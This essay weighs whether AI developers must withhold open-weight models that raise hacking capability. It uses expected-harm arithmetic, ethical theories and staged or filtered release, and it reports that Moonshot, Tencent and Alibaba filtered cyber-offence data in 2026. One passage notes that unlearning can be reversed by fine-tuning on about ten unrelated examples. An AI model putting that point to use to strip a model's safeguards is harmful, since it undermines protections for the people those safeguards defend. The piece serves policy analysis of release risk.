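Hofstadter put a similar dilemma to twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, they would each have earned $57. With these payoffs, a player could expect to earn more by cooperating only if each other player had more than a 71% chance of making the same choice as them, but only 56% of pairs chose alike. AI companies have different owners, governments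 and business models, so there is little reason to expect their choices to match more often.

Setting a precedent differs from making a decision that merely correlates with those of rivals. If a leading company withholds a model and its rivals follow its example, its decision has changed theirs, and causal decision theorists count this like any other effect. OpenAI's influence on Connor Leahy's decision not to publish his copy of GPT-2 was causal in this way. If a leader kept its decision secret until its rivals had made theirs, the decision couldn't set a precedent, though it would still be evidence of what like-minded rivals would choose. A developer that hopes others will follow should therefore announce its decision and explain it.

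### Four releases

Suppose releasing a developer's model would raise the best open-weight hacking capability from 60 to 65 on the 100-point scale. If the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale and a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, the release adds 500 units of expected harm and 50 units of benefit.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was a real example. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a government test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average. GLM-5.2, which the testing agencies considered the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The size of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 was uncertain because NIST, the US standards agency, based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks,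 which gave it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

Another developer has a model equivalent to nine that are already released and just as easy to use, so releasing it adds 6 units of benefit and no harm.

A weaker model might run on any phone. Suppose it brings 20 units of benefit, but 50 would-be attackers who can't use anything stronger would each do 0.6 units of harm with it, or 30 units in total.

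Finally, a developer may have a frontier model that a rival will probably match and publish in three months. Recent lags of about two to seven months make this plausible. As before, defenders need ten months to make repairs, and attackers do 10 units of harm a month until the repairs are complete. If the rival does publish and defenders start work today, waiting three months avoids 30 units of harm and loses 1.8 units of benefit. If defenders start only when the rival publishes, waiting avoids no harm.

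| Ground for a duty | First to exceed the best open model | Tenth equivalent model | Weaker model with wide reach | Frontier model, matched in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | Withhold for three months if repairs start now |
| Complicity | No duty without a joint project | No duty | No duty without a joint project | No duty without a joint project |
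| Fair shares | Withhold if comparable developers do | No duty | Take the precautions that others take | Withhold if the rival does |
| Kahn's duty of restraint | Withhold | No duty | Withhold | Withhold while it could help |
| Duty to seek collective rules | Press for rules | Press for rules | Press for rules | Press for rules |
| Correlated choice | Withhold if similar developers are still deciding | No duty | Weak, because the makers of small models vary so much | Withhold if the rival is likely to reason alike |

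None of these grounds gives a developer a duty to withhold the tenth model. The developer still has a duty to press for rules, which could prevent the next series of releases from going the same way.

The verdict on the weaker model could easily change, because wide reach also brings benefits, and the developer should publish the model if those benefits exceed 30 units. But developers could overlook the harm, because under a policy like DeepSeek's, which sorts models by capability, this model would get only a routine assessment.

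Correlated choice could matter most for the frontier model, because the rival hasn't yet decided whether to publish. But if defenders start repairs now, the developer has good reason to wait three months even if the rival is certain to publish, so it doesn't need the argument from correlated choice.

### How much sacrifice can others demand?

Withholding a model prevents users from adapting it or running it in private. It also makes defenders wait along with attackers, as in Commey's model. The developer can lose customers for its other products too. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which people had downloaded more than a billion times by January 2026, as a source of customers for its cloud business. But when a customer leaves one developer for another, the second gains most of what the first loses, so a developer that cares about everyone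 should count only the difference as a loss.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that the duty to help others never requires more of people than it would if everyone complied. Suppose that protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks would cost 50 units, or 5 for each of ten developers. If five refuse to pay, the other five would need to give 10 each to cover the full cost. Murphy thinks they may stop at 5. Many people find this too lenient. If two adults see two children drowning in a shallow pond and one adult walks away, the other should surely save both.

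Even if Murphy is right, his limit applies to duties to help people, not to the duty not to harm them. A driver isn't allowed to run someone over just because other drivers are reckless. The developer whose release would add 500 units of expected harm should therefore withhold its model even if no rival shows restraint, and even if doing so means sacrificing far more than its fair share. A limit is more plausible when a developer's own release would do little harm and it is withholding mainly to support a common effort. In that case, the developer can fairly stop withholding if the effort is collapsing.

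How much the developer would have to sacrifice still matters. A start-up may go bankrupt if it can't publish its only model, whereas a company like Alibaba can sell hosted access. Contractualists would give the start-up's complaint more weight, but they would have to compare it with that of a patient whose hospital is offline. The conflict is easier to resolve if the developer can prevent most of the harm without giving up the whole release.

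### Options between release and refusal

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green-zone models. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone ones. The framework also recommends setting the threshold for dangerous capabilities lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

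DeepSeek assesses hosted access separately from publishing the weights. Hosted access reaches most ordinary users, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

A delay does more good when defenders get early access. Z.ai let its security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights last. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August. For the frontier model that a rival will match in three months, such warnings could determine whether waiting avoids 30 units of harm or none. But the developer has to choose whom to warn, and it is less likely to warn a small clinic than a bank.

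Developers can also release a model in stages and stop if an early stage goes badly. They can give more people access at each stage or release larger versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Letting only approved people download the weights is riskier, since any of them can pass on the file. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly.

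A developer may instead try to remove a dangerous capability before release. The framework describes filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. Models trained this way resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models whose developers tried to fix them after training, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. By contrast, "unlearning" tries to make a trained model forget something, and researchers have undone it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

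Filtering training data has limits too. A user can give the model the missing information in a document or let it search the web. Researchers also don't know exactly which training texts produce which abilities. In hacking, the same skill may serve attackers and defenders, because both need to find the flaw.

### What three Chinese companies disclosed

Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba all announced in October or November 2026 that they had removed hacking material from a new model's training data. Moonshot gave the most informative figures. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed such material from the texts and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without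 the safety measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

Filtering therefore removed about a tenth of the score, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that aim, it could still publish a model that is better at hacking than every other open-weight model, as long as closed models remain ahead. On the numbers used above, such a release could add hundreds of units of expected harm.

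Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept training material about finding and repairing flaws, but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Defenders also test their own systems for weaknesses, so they lose some help too. Tencent said its security specialists had found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. It planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

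Alibaba sorted Qwen4-Max's training data by the purpose of each task. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes a company statement that an internal review found the model substantially better at cyberdefence and better protected against offensive use. Alibaba didn't publish the model's weights, though Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that it promised smaller versions of the series soon. Withholding the weights is weak evidence of restraint, because Jordamøn traces Alibaba's practice of keeping its best models closed to September 2025 and attributes it to the company's cloud revenue targets.

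*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's developer also excluded attack code and malware from the training data. The developer rated the remaining risk partly by comparing the model with similar open-weight models, so the rating could stay the same even as all of them became more dangerous.

Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. The companies also had a legal reason to do it. In October, about a week before Moonshot's announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The threat of a ban could explain why three companies took the same precaution within weeks, though they may also have followed one another's example or reasoned alike. If the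 ministry weakens or drops the proposal, their next models will give a better idea of how much they were willing to do without it.
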